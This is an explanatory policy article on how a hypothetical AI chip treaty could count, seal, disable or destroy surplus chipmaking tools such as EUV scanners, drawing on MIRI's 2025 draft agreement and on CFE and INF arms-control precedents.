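# Verified destruction or permanent disablement of surplus chipmaking equipment

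## Chipmaking tools and why a treaty might remove some of them

Verified destruction of surplus chipmaking equipment is an arms control measure for artificial intelligence that no treaty yet contains. If states agreed to limit their output of AI chips, the specialized processors used to train and run large AI models, they would own more chipmaking machines than they needed for the permitted output. Under this measure, they would scrap the surplus machines or damage them beyond practical repair in front of inspectors. A state that left the treaty with these machines still working could restart production fairly soon. Destroying them would cause a longer delay because the state would have to find or build replacements, and very few companies make the most advanced machines.

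The nearest precedents for destroying chipmaking tools involve weapons. States cut up tanks under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) and missiles under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF), and UN inspectors oversaw the destruction of weapons plants in Iraq after 1991. A chipmaking tool is a harder case than a tank because its owner has an ordinary civilian use for it.

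### How a fab makes an AI chip

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 30 centimeters across, and builds circuits on it layer by layer. The transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, are at the bottom, with many layers of metal wiring above them. Most layers go through roughly the same cycle. A deposition tool covers the wafer with a thin film, and another machine spreads a light-sensitive coating, the resist, over the film. A scanner then projects a pattern onto the resist from a plate called a mask. A chemical bath washes away part of the resist, and an etcher removes the film wherever the resist no longer protects it. After the wafer is cleaned and polished, the cycle starts again. An advanced processor needs dozens of these cycles and many hundreds of separate steps, so a wafer spends months in the fab before it can be cut into chips.

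Scanners determine how fine the pattern can be. The better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometers and can print much smaller features in one exposure. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, notes to the draft treaty). A fab without EUV can still print finer patterns than a DUV scanner can in one exposure by splitting a dense pattern over several exposures. This takes longer, spoils more wafers, and requires more etching and deposition for every extra exposure. Because the tool classes partly substitute for one another, a treaty that counted only EUV scanners would still let fabs make the same chips more slowly.

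Etchers mostly use plasma, an electrically charged gas, inside a vacuum chamber. The plasma has to cut straight down without cutting sideways under the resist, which is hard when a hole is many times deeper than it is wide. Some deposition tools let gases react on the wafer's surface, others knock atoms off a metal target so that they settle on the wafer, and the most precise build a film one atomic layer at a time. An advanced fab has many more etching and deposition chambers than scanners, and they come from several manufacturers, which matters to anyone who has to count them.

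An AI chip also needs memory. Its logic die, which does the arithmetic, sits in one package beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and memory makers use their own scanners, etchers and deposition tools. Scher and colleagues therefore count HBM fabrication as a stage of AI chip production, along with logic fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly. At several points, the supply chain depends on a few companies or plants. By their account, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate HBM, and probably only two or three plants support the process TSMC uses for most AI chips. They add that China has its own emerging supply chain.

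None of these tools is specific to AI. The circuit's design is in the masks, and the instructions for building it are in the recipe, the list of gases, temperatures and exposure settings that engineers load into the machines. With different masks and a different recipe, the same production line can make phone processors or ordinary server chips. Scher and colleagues concede that some of the processes behind AI chips also make smartphone chips, but they expect inspectors to identify finished AI chips with little trouble, since current ones have a large HBM capacity and circuitry specialized for multiplying matrices. They are probably right about chips, but a scanner used last year for phone processors looks the same as one used for AI accelerators. The parties to a treaty therefore cannot identify surplus tools by type. They have to estimate how many tools the permitted production needs, including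 production for phones and servers, and treat the rest, after an agreed reserve, as surplus.

### Why idle tools shorten breakout time

Breakout time is the time between a state's decision to abandon the limits and its production of a militarily or strategically significant quantity of AI chips. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it usually means the time a state would need to make enough fissile material for one bomb. (Scher and colleagues measure to a later point, when someone succeeds in building superintelligence, so their breakout times measure something different from a chip treaty's.) Breakout time matters in comparison with the time other states need to notice the breach, agree that it is one and respond.

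To a first approximation, three delays add up:

T = s + c + Q / R

Here s is the time it takes to get the tools running, c is the time a wafer takes to pass through the fab and packaging, Q is the number of chips that counts as significant, and R is monthly output once everything is running. Idle tools reduce s, because the state already has machines it would otherwise have to order or invent, and they increase R.

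In an example with invented numbers, a state has ten production lines that can each make 10,000 AI chips a month, and a treaty permits it to run two of them. The significant quantity is 600,000 chips, a wafer takes four months from start to packaged chip, and stored lines take two months to restart. If the eight surplus lines are still in the building, the state has 600,000 chips a little under twelve months after it decides to break the treaty. If they are gone, the two permitted lines need 34 months, and new lines that took three years to equip would come too late to help.

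If the treaty instead permits eight lines and only two are surplus, the state needs about ten and a half months with the spare lines and eleven and a half without them. Scrapping the surplus tools therefore adds about one month. The benefit of removing surplus equipment depends heavily on how low the treaty sets permitted production, and under a generous limit it may be too small to justify negotiating over.

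The formula also assumes that the state has everything else it needs, including all the tool classes in the right proportions (the scarcest one fixes R), trained engineers, spare parts, masks and chemicals. A current case illustrates how these constraints can limit the value of a stock of tools. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML DUV scanners for three years of expansion, which makes a ban on new sales less effective. The same article says the remaining leverage is in servicing, because without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese fabs (the share of working chips per wafer) would fall within 12 to 18 months. The article gives no derivation for either figure. If they are even roughly right, stored tools are very valuable to a state that breaks out fast, but less so to one that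 must run them for years against its suppliers' wishes.

Existing chips are a bigger complication, because a state that seizes the AI chips in its own data centers has a significant quantity on the first day, whatever has happened to its fabs. Scher and colleagues treat this as a serious objection to their own plan, which lets existing chips keep running. They suggest, without calculating it, that a country might need "a decade or more" to build the necessary infrastructure if states decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain behind them. Scrapping only surplus tools would cause a shorter delay, and how much shorter depends on how the treaty handles existing chips and the tools that remain in permitted use.

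A treaty can leave a surplus tool stored under seal, disabled or destroyed. These conditions differ mainly in how long the owner would need to get a working tool again. A stored tool stays intact but out of use, with seals, cameras or inspectors to show that nobody has moved or run it. The owner can break the seal at any time, so the protection comes from alerting others when that happens. Disablement means removing, locking or damaging parts so that the tool cannot run, and it counts as permanent only if repair would take about as long as replacement. Destruction means physically damaging the tool so that neither it nor its critical parts can be repaired. A critical part is one that the tool cannot work without and that is slow or impossible to obtain elsewhere. In the formula, s is the time to restart a stored tool, repair a disabled one, or buy or build a replacement for a destroyed one.

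### What the 2025 draft agreement provides

Scher and colleagues belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research organization that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Their draft agreement, published in November 2025, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body (CTB) would coordinate inspections.

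AI chip production could continue under this agreement. Under Article VI, the CTB monitors the plants, and any plant it cannot monitor must stop producing AI chips until monitoring is possible. Three paragraphs of the article are relevant to surplus tools.

Paragraph 3 covers plants that close or change products. The CTB would oversee the process, and the monitoring requirement would end if the owner carried it out satisfactorily. The draft does not define "satisfactorily" or specify where the scanners go. A fab that had switched from AI accelerators to phone processors could in principle satisfy the CTB and leave monitoring with all its tools still in place. The CTB would have some basis for continuing to monitor it, because paragraph 1 also covers facilities "potentially producing" AI chips, but the draft leaves the definitions to an unwritten annex.

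Paragraph 4 bars parties from selling or transferring AI chip manufacturing equipment unless the CTB authorizes and tracks the transfer. For transfers between parties, the Executive Council must agree by consensus after weighing the risk that the recipient will divert the equipment or withdraw from the agreement. For transfers to non-parties, there is a presumption of denial. The rules for chips are looser, with a presumption of approval for transfers between parties. Scher and colleagues give the reason that AI chips typically last only a few years, whereas manufacturing capacity goes on producing chips for many years, and they worry about a country that joins, builds up a supply chain and then leaves. The case for removing surplus tools is similar. But paragraph 4 covers only transfers, so it lets a country that already has part of the supply chain when it joins, as the United States and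 China do, keep what it has.

A second gap is that parties may freely transfer equipment for making advanced chips that are not AI chips. The same scanner can be used for both kinds of chip, so someone would have to decide whether to classify it as restricted, and the owner of a surplus tool would have reason to want it classified as unrestricted.

Paragraph 7 comes closest to addressing surplus equipment. It lets the Executive Council limit total annual production of AI chips, with the express aim of preventing an accumulation of excess production capacity "that could enable rapid breakout from the Agreement." The limits should leave room to replace aging chips and for modest expansion. But capping output doesn't remove capacity, because a fab that makes half as many chips as before still has all its tools. The lower the Council sets the cap, the more of those tools stand idle. Used on its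 own, the paragraph would help by stopping new capacity from paying for itself, but it would also create a surplus of existing tools.

The draft treaty does not require a state to destroy surplus tools while it remains a party. Under Article XV, however, a state must give twelve months' notice of withdrawal, and during that time it must either place its "ASI-enabling assets" under control approved by the Executive Council or make them permanently inoperable. The draft gives advanced chipmaking equipment as an example of such an asset. Article XII allows states to use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force against a project to build superintelligence. Such action must end when, for example, the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the relevant assets.

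The clause's weak point is that the duty begins only when a state announces its withdrawal. Compliance then depends on a government that has just decided the treaty no longer serves it, and a government that breaks out without notice never triggers the duty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures go beyond what they readily find in the history of withdrawal provisions, and they note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the resulting sanctions. In the clause's favor, it imposes no burden while the treaty holds, and it lets states keep expensive machines that they might legitimately want to use again. It is unsettled what "permanently inoperable" means for a scanner, because the clause refers back to Article V, whose rules, including the one on destruction certificates, concern chips.

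The gap is at least partly deliberate. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down production and destroying chips, but preferred monitoring because they think it is feasible to track chips and verify their use. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives monitoring or shutdown as the options for production facilities. On withdrawal, it mentions the twelve months' notice, steps the CTB and the Council may take to ensure that the departing state does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence, and that state's duty to cooperate.

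### Other proposals, and the talks at the end of 2026

A more drastic plan came from the same institute a few months before the draft. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) sketch a "Chip Production Moratorium," a worldwide pause in the production of new AI chips. They think it is feasible because chip production is expensive, large-scale and fragile, and because rival states could easily check for themselves that nobody was making new cutting-edge chips. Their five measures against chip manufacturing are watching for new fabs, restricting equipment and materials, inspecting fabs, verifiably shutting fabs down, and requiring governance mechanisms in new chips. The list does not include scrapping tools. They rate the technology for a verified shutdown as ready now, and give satellite images and electricity monitoring as examples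 of how to check it.

Those methods can show that a fab is shut down, but not that restarting it would take long. A moratorium that closed the world's AI chip lines but left their tools intact would create a larger surplus than any other plan discussed here. Barnett and colleagues hope that such a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades. For the tools to stay unused that long, either every government with a closed fab has to keep its resolve, or someone has to destroy or permanently disable the tools.

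The general reports on verification address questions other than the removal of chipmaking tools. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers three goals: locating AI computing hardware, confirming that known hardware is not carrying out a large training run, and checking that evaluations of AI models are authentic. It discusses fabs mainly as a place to start tracking chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only oversight of computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so it does not cover the machines that made the chips. A 2026 proposal that would require states to scrap surplus tools may exist, but none has become a standard reference in the debate.

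Official diplomacy is even further behind. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries agreed in September to open talks. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the agenda that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out on November 10 covers testing models before release, human control and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The agenda does not appear to include chipmaking equipment. Governments argue over that equipment as a matter of export controls. In early December, the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the MATCH Act, a US bill that could further restrict ASML's sales to China, "extremely unwise," according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily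 Online.

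## Counting the tools and deciding which are surplus

Before anyone can scrap surplus tools, the parties have to agree how many tools each state owns and how many it may keep. Each state lists its tools in a baseline declaration, with serial numbers and locations, and inspectors check later reductions against that list. A state may keep the number of tools it needs for its permitted output, plus a reserve, and the rest are surplus.

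Existing proposals don't go this far. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. By their classification, two include a cap on chip production and three include fab inspections, but none includes both. They have no category for a register of chipmaking tools. They say that tracking the equipment as well as the chips would strengthen controls on fabs, but they don't consider it urgent because nobody could currently build a secret fab capable of making frontier AI chips. That reason doesn't apply to surplus tools, which would mostly be in known fabs.

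### Declaring every tool

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes a register of AI chips that could be a model for a tool register. Each party would have 120 days to list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in its larger clusters. It would then update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until the treaty's technical body certified their destruction. This last rule would be especially useful for tools, because a scanner without its light source looks like scrap but can work again once someone fits a new one.

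The declaration needs a longer entry for a tool than for a chip. Two scanners of the same model can run at different speeds if one owner has bought an upgrade. An etcher usually has several process chambers around a central unit that moves the wafers, and its capacity depends on the number of chambers. The declaration should therefore give each tool's configuration as well as its serial number. It should also cover machines outside any fab, such as those in crates, in transit, at a dealer's warehouse or with a refurbisher.

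Owners will ask for exemptions, which might resemble those in the 1990 *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (CFE). The treaty left out weapons that were still in manufacture, in use only for research and development, in historical collections, awaiting disposal or export, or crossing the treaty area within seven days. It also left out some vehicles and helicopters that internal security forces held. Most of these have counterparts in the chip industry, such as a scanner on ASML's assembly floor, a research institute's etcher, or a used deposition tool waiting for a foreign buyer. Each exemption is reasonable, but an owner could also use it to keep a machine out of the count. Under the CFE Treaty, a state that reported unusually high numbers in some of these categories for more than two annual exchanges in a row had to explain why if asked. The parties to a chip treaty probably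 cannot wait three years for an explanation, so it would be safer to cap the number of exempt tools from the start.

### Checking the list against toolmakers' records

Nuclear treaties often require countries to declare what they have and then allow inspectors to check. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest of these systems have had no known major failures. But an earlier system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Chip inspectors would face the same problem, because visiting every declared fab could confirm that the listed tools are there but would not uncover tools kept at undeclared sites.

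Toolmakers' shipping records can reveal such a tool. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 puts that year's sales at 535 systems, few enough to track individually. Chips are far harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research organization Epoch AI, which linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Even the trade press has identified some buyers of the newest scanners. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* names Intel as the buyer of the first EXE:5200B, ASML's most advanced model, and places another machine at SK hynix's M16 fab in Icheon, South Korea.

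The check itself is a subtraction:

Missing tools = tools delivered − tools scrapped or exported − tools declared

Suppose toolmakers and dealers have delivered 34 scanners to a state. If the state declares 30 and can document that it scrapped or exported another two, then two are missing.

Service records help after delivery because they show where a machine is and whether anyone is running it. ASML's *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* attributes the growth in service and upgrade sales in 2025 mainly to a larger installed base, heavier use of the machines by certain customers and more upgrades of EUV scanners. ASML evidently has a good idea of how heavily its customers use their machines. It also reports that customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on its newest type of EUV scanner by the end of 2025. If a scanner disappears from the service records, inspectors should ask whether its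 owner has stopped running it or somebody else is maintaining it.

These records are best for EUV scanners, which have a single maker. Etchers and deposition tools come from several companies, and inspectors would need records from all of them, including Chinese toolmakers whose government might be the party under inspection. Used machines also pass through dealers, who have less reason than ASML to keep track of them. ASML says it reuses 90 percent of the parts that come back from customers and its own factory, so the records should track critical parts as well as whole machines.

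### From permitted output to a number of scanners

A treaty would probably set its limit in chips, but fabs process wafers, so the parties would first have to convert the limit into wafers. To use invented numbers, suppose a wafer holds 60 large AI chips and half of them work. A limit of 7.2 million chips a year then allows 240,000 wafers. An owner could get a higher wafer limit by understating the yield. Claiming 40 percent would allow 300,000 wafers, enough to make 9 million chips at the real yield of 50 percent.

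The number of scanners follows from the number of wafers:

N = (W × L) / (r × h × u)

W is the number of permitted wafers a year, L the number of exposures each wafer needs, r the number of wafers a scanner exposes in an hour, h the hours in a year, and u the share of those hours that the scanner is in use. The top of the fraction is the number of exposures the fab must make in a year, and the bottom is the number one scanner can make in that time.

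*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a skeptical forecast that includes an estimate of the world's chipmaking capacity, supplies values for three of these. It assumes about 20 EUV exposures for a logic wafer, 160 wafers an hour and 84 percent uptime. With the 240,000 wafers from above:

N = (240,000 × 20) / (160 × 8,760 × 0.84) = 4.08

The fab therefore needs five scanners. Since any of them can break down, the treaty might allow one spare for every five scanners or part of five, for a total of six. If the state declared 30, the other 24 are surplus.

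At these rates, six scanners could still expose about 353,000 wafers a year, nearly 50% more than the treaty permits. The original 30 could expose almost 1.8 million, more than seven times the limit, so scrapping 24 removes most of the excess. The remaining excess comes from rounding up the number of scanners and from keeping one in reserve. The CFE Treaty allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks but no more than 16,500 in active units, and the rest had to stay at designated storage sites. A chip treaty could likewise keep the sixth scanner under seal until another fails.

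The result is sensitive to the inputs, some of which are rough. If scanners are in use 70 percent of the time instead of 84, N rises to 4.9, so the fab still needs five. Scanner speed matters more. ASML says its current standard EUV model exposes 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for its predecessor. A fab with only the newer machines needs three.

Scanners may also produce less in practice than the formula predicts. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* calculates about 60,000 wafers a year for a single scanner. But it also estimates that the world had around 150 EUV scanners in 2022, and that half the supply chain built on them could make about two million wafers of AI chips a year, or only about 27,000 per scanner. Slower old machines and scanners that are not fully loaded may explain part of the gap. At 27,000 wafers each, the same fab needs nine scanners.

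| Assumptions | N | Scanners kept, with reserve | Surplus out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 wafers an hour, 84 percent in use | 4.1 | 6 | 24 |
| 160 wafers an hour, 70 percent in use | 4.9 | 6 | 24 |
| 230 wafers an hour, 84 percent in use | 2.8 | 4 | 26 |
| 27,000 wafers per scanner a year | 8.9 | 11 | 19 |
| As in the first row, plus 900,000 wafers of other chips | 19.4 | 24 | 6 |

An owner who wants to keep machines will argue for assuming slow scanners, frequent breakdowns and many exposures per wafer. The other parties should care most about how much the machines could produce if a government rushed production. That is a reason to use the best rates a fab has achieved, and to address the owner's fear of breakdowns with a sealed reserve.

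Negotiators could avoid much of this argument by agreeing on the number of tools directly, as they did with weapons in the CFE Treaty. The treaty allowed each of the two alliances 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armored combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, and no country had to prove how many it needed. A state's "reduction liability" was the number in each category that it had to eliminate within 40 months to comply. The formula is probably most useful for preparing for a similar negotiation, after which the agreed number for each class of tool would be written into the treaty.

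A fixed limit on the number of scanners would go out of date if the scanners got faster, though. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, Dassen described customer interest in upgrades as "quite high," including upgrades that make installed machines expose wafers faster. If the six remaining scanners went from 160 to 230 wafers an hour, they could expose about 508,000 wafers a year, more than twice the limit. A state with a mixture of old and new scanners could also exceed the limit by scrapping only the slow ones. Limiting the scanners' combined speed, here to 960 wafers an hour, would prevent both.

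### When the fab also makes other chips

The example so far assumes that the fab makes nothing but AI chips. Most advanced fabs also make phone or server processors, and the parties have to add the exposures for every permitted product before dividing by what one scanner can do:

N = (W₁ × L₁ + W₂ × L₂ + …) / (r × h × u)

Suppose the fab also processes 900,000 wafers of phone processors a year, again with 20 exposures each. N rises to 19.4, so the fab needs 20 scanners and keeps 24 with the reserve. Only six of the 30 are now surplus. If the government later put all 24 to work on AI chips, they could expose about 1.4 million wafers a year, which is almost six times the limit, compared with a little over seven times before the scrapping. Destroying six very expensive machines would have reduced the state's potential output by only a fifth.

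In a mixed fab, then, compliance depends much more on checking what the fab makes. Barnett and colleagues suggest on-site inspections to confirm that a fab makes no more than a maximum number of chips, or only authorized designs. These inspections work as long as the government lets inspectors in, and it would stop letting them in during a breakout.

A treaty could instead cap all advanced wafers, whatever chips they carry. This would create a much larger surplus, but it would also ration phones and servers, which few governments would accept to limit AI. A more modest rule would base the allowance for other chips on average production over the few years before negotiations began. Otherwise, owners would submit optimistic forecasts of phone sales, since each extra 60,000 wafers or so would let them keep another scanner.

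### Etchers and deposition tools

A count of EUV scanners covers only part of a fab. Advanced wafers also need DUV exposures, which require their own values for L and r. ASML now also sells a scanner for advanced packaging, the stage at which a manufacturer joins the logic die and the memory. *AI/ML Algorithms and Applications in VLSI Design and Technology* (2022) lists oxidation, diffusion, ion implantation and metallization as stages of chipmaking alongside lithography and etching, so a treaty that counted only scanners, etchers and deposition tools would leave some machines out.

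The formula works for etchers if L is the number of times a wafer passes through that type of etcher and r is the number of wafers one chamber processes in an hour. With invented figures of 100 passes and 12 wafers an hour, and the same 84 percent uptime, 240,000 wafers need 272 chambers, or 68 machines with four chambers each. If the treaty limited machines but not chambers, an owner could keep 68 machines and still raise capacity by adding a fifth chamber to as many as had room for it.

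Etchers are not interchangeable either. A chamber for cutting very deep, narrow holes may be unsuitable for shaping transistors. Deposition machines also differ, and one that builds films one atomic layer at a time can't replace one that quickly coats a wafer with metal. If the count used a single total for all etchers, a state could give up the types it had in excess and keep all the types that limited its output. The count therefore has to be by type, and the parties will argue about the boundaries between types.

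Counting each type of tool separately is a precaution, because DUV scanners can partly replace EUV scanners. A state that scrapped its EUV scanners but kept a large stock of DUV scanners, etchers and deposition tools could still return to making advanced chips, though more slowly. The scarcest tools determine what a fab can produce, so a strict count of scanners alone would probably provide most of the protection while EUV scanners remain so scarce.

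### How a baseline fails

All these calculations start from the declaration, and two Cold War treaties show how a state can shrink its declaration without breaking any rule.

The CFE Treaty applied only between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. During the negotiations, from January 1989 until the signing on November 19, 1990, the Soviet Union moved much of its equipment east of the Urals. The Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) put the total at 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armored combat vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces. About half of the tanks went to units in the eastern Soviet Union and the rest into storage. *The CFE Treaty*, a US Senate account, says the Soviet Union moved the equipment because it was making unilateral cuts, because it had agreed to leave several Central European countries, and because its defense establishment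 wanted to avoid the treaty's destruction requirements. Officials had told the senators that the Soviet Union would have to destroy some 100,000 pieces of equipment, but more than half of them had left Europe.

The Soviet Union also relabeled equipment that stayed in Europe. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, the data the Soviet Union handed over at the signing left out more than 6,000 items that should have counted toward the limits. These included weapons in coastal defense units and the naval infantry. The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) lists a combined 933 tanks in those forces.

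The other parties objected, and on June 14, 1991, the Soviet Union answered with two statements. It accepted legally binding limits on the relabeled equipment. For the area beyond the Urals, it pledged to destroy or convert to civilian use at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armored combat vehicles and 7,000 pieces of artillery by the end of 1995, about a quarter of what it had moved. It also promised to report where it stored the rest, to store each category separately, and not to keep the weapons in complete sets that could quickly equip a division. The last promise would suit chipmaking tools, because a full production line crated in one warehouse is more dangerous than the same machines in separate countries.

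Russia, which inherited the pledge, was slow to carry it out. Shortly before the deadline, the Jamestown Foundation reported that Russia had destroyed only 1,141 tanks, 608 armored vehicles and 2,709 artillery systems, and that Russia blamed a lack of money. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* reports that Russia did not meet the tank commitment until a dozen years after the pledge. It also notes that the original move violated no international commitment, although NATO thought it contrary to the spirit of the talks.

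The INF Treaty had no such geographical gap, since it banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles everywhere, but it did not bind other countries. About two years before signing it, the Soviet Union transferred 72 SS-23 missiles, 24 each, to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany (Arms Control Association, *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s*, 1997). It then declared 239 SS-23s of its own, and US inspectors watched it destroy all of them. The 72 transferred missiles, nearly a quarter of the combined total, were not on the list, so working missiles remained in Europe even though the destruction was flawlessly verified.

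The missiles became known in early 1990 only because East Germany's new government disclosed them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Czechoslovakia Confirms It May Possess Banned SS-23s* (1990), Moscow replied that the missiles had changed hands before the treaty and were no longer its responsibility. US officials accused it of bad faith, though some suspected a paperwork error. Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee and a skeptic about arms control, drew a harsher conclusion in *The SS-23 Issue* (1990). His account of the numbers is damaging whatever one thinks of his politics. The Pentagon had estimated "over 75" missiles, accepted a Soviet figure of 200 at the signing, and then learned of another 39 before the treaty took effect. The United States had no independent count of production to check these figures against.

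Removing the transferred missiles took years because the new owners had never signed the treaty. Bulgaria and Slovakia at first refused to destroy them, citing cost, the environment and security. Slovakia destroyed the last parts of its missiles in October 2000 with American funding, according to the Arms Control Association's *Slovakia Completes Destruction of SS-23s* (2000). Bulgaria finished destroying its missiles in 2002.

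Chipmaking tools offer similar opportunities. During negotiations, a state could move scanners to a country that did not plan to join, or assign them to a research institute or military laboratory that the treaty exempted. A company could sell them to a friendly buyer abroad on the understanding that it could get them back. It could also leave new machines in their crates to keep them off a fab's list of installed equipment. The crates would not look suspicious, since the Chinese memory makers built up a three-year stock of DUV scanners through ordinary purchases under the threat of export controls, and heise online notes that more than a year passes between the delivery of a scanner and the sale of chips from a new production line. ASML also had €38.8 billion in undelivered orders, and a treaty would have to specify whose total includes those machines.

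The best way to account for tools moved abroad is to set the cut-off date before the talks begin and hold each state responsible for every tool delivered to it up to that date, wherever the tool is now. A scanner sold abroad would still count as the selling state's until the buyer's government joined the treaty and declared it. This would have been difficult with the SS-23 missile because only the Soviet Union had production figures. It is feasible for EUV scanners because ASML is based outside most of the countries that use them and knows how many it has delivered. The baseline would be less reliable for etchers and deposition tools, especially where a state makes its own.

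Small errors matter more as the permitted number falls. The two missing scanners in the earlier example are a small addition to a declared stock of 30, but they would add a third to the six that the state may keep, and they could expose about 118,000 wafers a year, half the permitted output. A treaty could count missing tools against the owner's allowance. The state could then keep only four scanners until it accounted for the missing two, which would give its chipmakers good reason to help find them.

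## Choosing between storage, disablement and destruction

Once the parties agree that 24 of a state's 30 scanners are surplus, they have to decide whether to seal, disable or destroy those 24. The choice depends largely on how soon the owner could have them running again. Toolmakers and chipmakers have published enough about these delays for a rough comparison.

### Restarting a stored scanner

Nobody appears to have published how long it takes to restart a scanner after years in storage. The closest guide is the installation time for new scanners, because engineers would have to do much the same work on a crated one.

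The Japanese chipmaker Rapidus may hold the record for the shortest time from delivery of an EUV scanner to first exposure. It received its first EUV scanner in December 2024 and exposed a pattern with it on April 1, 2025, according to TrendForce (2025). Its chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, said nobody else in the world had done this within three months of delivery.

Intel took longer with High-NA scanners, a newer type of EUV machine that prints finer features. The first one it bought weighs 165 tons and arrived in Oregon in December 2023. Assembly took just under five months, according to All About Industries' *High-NA-EUV facility set up in 5 months*, and Intel began calibrating the machine only in April 2024. A later model took about five months from shipment to the end of acceptance testing, in which the buyer checks that the machine performs as the contract requires. Van Gerven (2025)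 reported in late July that it had shipped (*ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner*) and in mid-December that it had passed (*Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*).

Three to five months per scanner is therefore a reasonable estimate for installation, but a scanner that has passed its tests may still not be ready for production. SemiAnalysis notes that preparing masks for a new type of scanner traditionally takes many months after acceptance, because engineers adjust the masks using measurements from wafers the scanner has printed. Intel and ASML avoided nearly all of that delay by making the adjustments without such measurements. The owner of a stored scanner could also avoid most of it by keeping the old masks and settings. A treaty that relied on storage might therefore require owners to give those up too.

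Preparing a building for a scanner can take longer than installing the scanner. Intel needed 18 months of design and construction to prepare its Fab 34 in Ireland for an EUV scanner. A scanner sealed in its old bay needs no such work, but if the treaty made the owner move it to a warehouse and convert the bay to another use, the owner would have to rebuild the bay before reinstalling the scanner. Restoring an old bay would probably be quicker than preparing a new fab, but even if it took half as long, it would take longer than installing the scanner.

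### Replacing a destroyed scanner

An EUV scanner arrives more than a year after a customer orders it, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Assembly and testing account for less than half of that time. They used to take about 22 weeks, and ASML is trying to cut that to 15 or 16. Customers presumably spend the rest waiting for a production slot and components, so faster assembly alone would not shorten the wait by much.

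ASML shipped 48 EUV scanners and 131 immersion DUV scanners in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. (Immersion scanners, the most capable DUV machines, print smaller patterns by keeping a layer of water between the lens and the wafer.) ASML (2026) puts its capacity for 2026 at around 65 standard EUV scanners and 130 immersion scanners. It plans to raise both by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85 and 170, and is looking into another 30 percent increase for 2028. It sold 17 EUV scanners in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). That is a yearly rate of 68, roughly in line with its EUV capacity for 2026.

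By July 2026, ASML had sold nearly all the EUV scanners it expected to build in 2027 and a substantial number of those for 2028. By October, it expected demand to exceed its planned supply in both years, and some customers were asking about delivery in 2029 and 2030, according to International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). A state that ordered a replacement scanner now might have to wait two years or more. The wait would be shorter if its chipmakers already had orders placed, so a treaty that required scanners to be destroyed would also have to cancel or count outstanding orders.

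Under the treaty, chipmakers with idle scanners would cancel their orders, so ASML could probably supply a treaty-breaker much faster than the current backlog suggests. If orders stayed low for years, though, ASML and its suppliers would have to shrink, and they could take a long time to build up production again. Destruction might therefore delay a treaty-breaker less in the treaty's first few years than later on.

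### Repairing a disabled scanner

The time needed to repair a disabled scanner depends on which part is missing and who has it. If inspectors keep the part in a nearby safe and the owner's government can seize it, disabling the scanner is hardly better than sealing it. If inspectors destroy the part, the owner has to order another from a maker that also needs such parts for new scanners.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the first replacement part arrives after nine months, one more arrives each month, and each takes two months to fit and test. The first scanner would run again after 11 months and the twenty-fourth after 34. Twenty-four parts would be enough for more than a quarter of the EUV scanners ASML plans to build in 2027, so ASML and its other customers would notice the order. If inspectors had removed different parts from different scanners, the owner might avoid ordering anything,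 since it could strip some machines to repair the others.

### Return times for the 24 scanners

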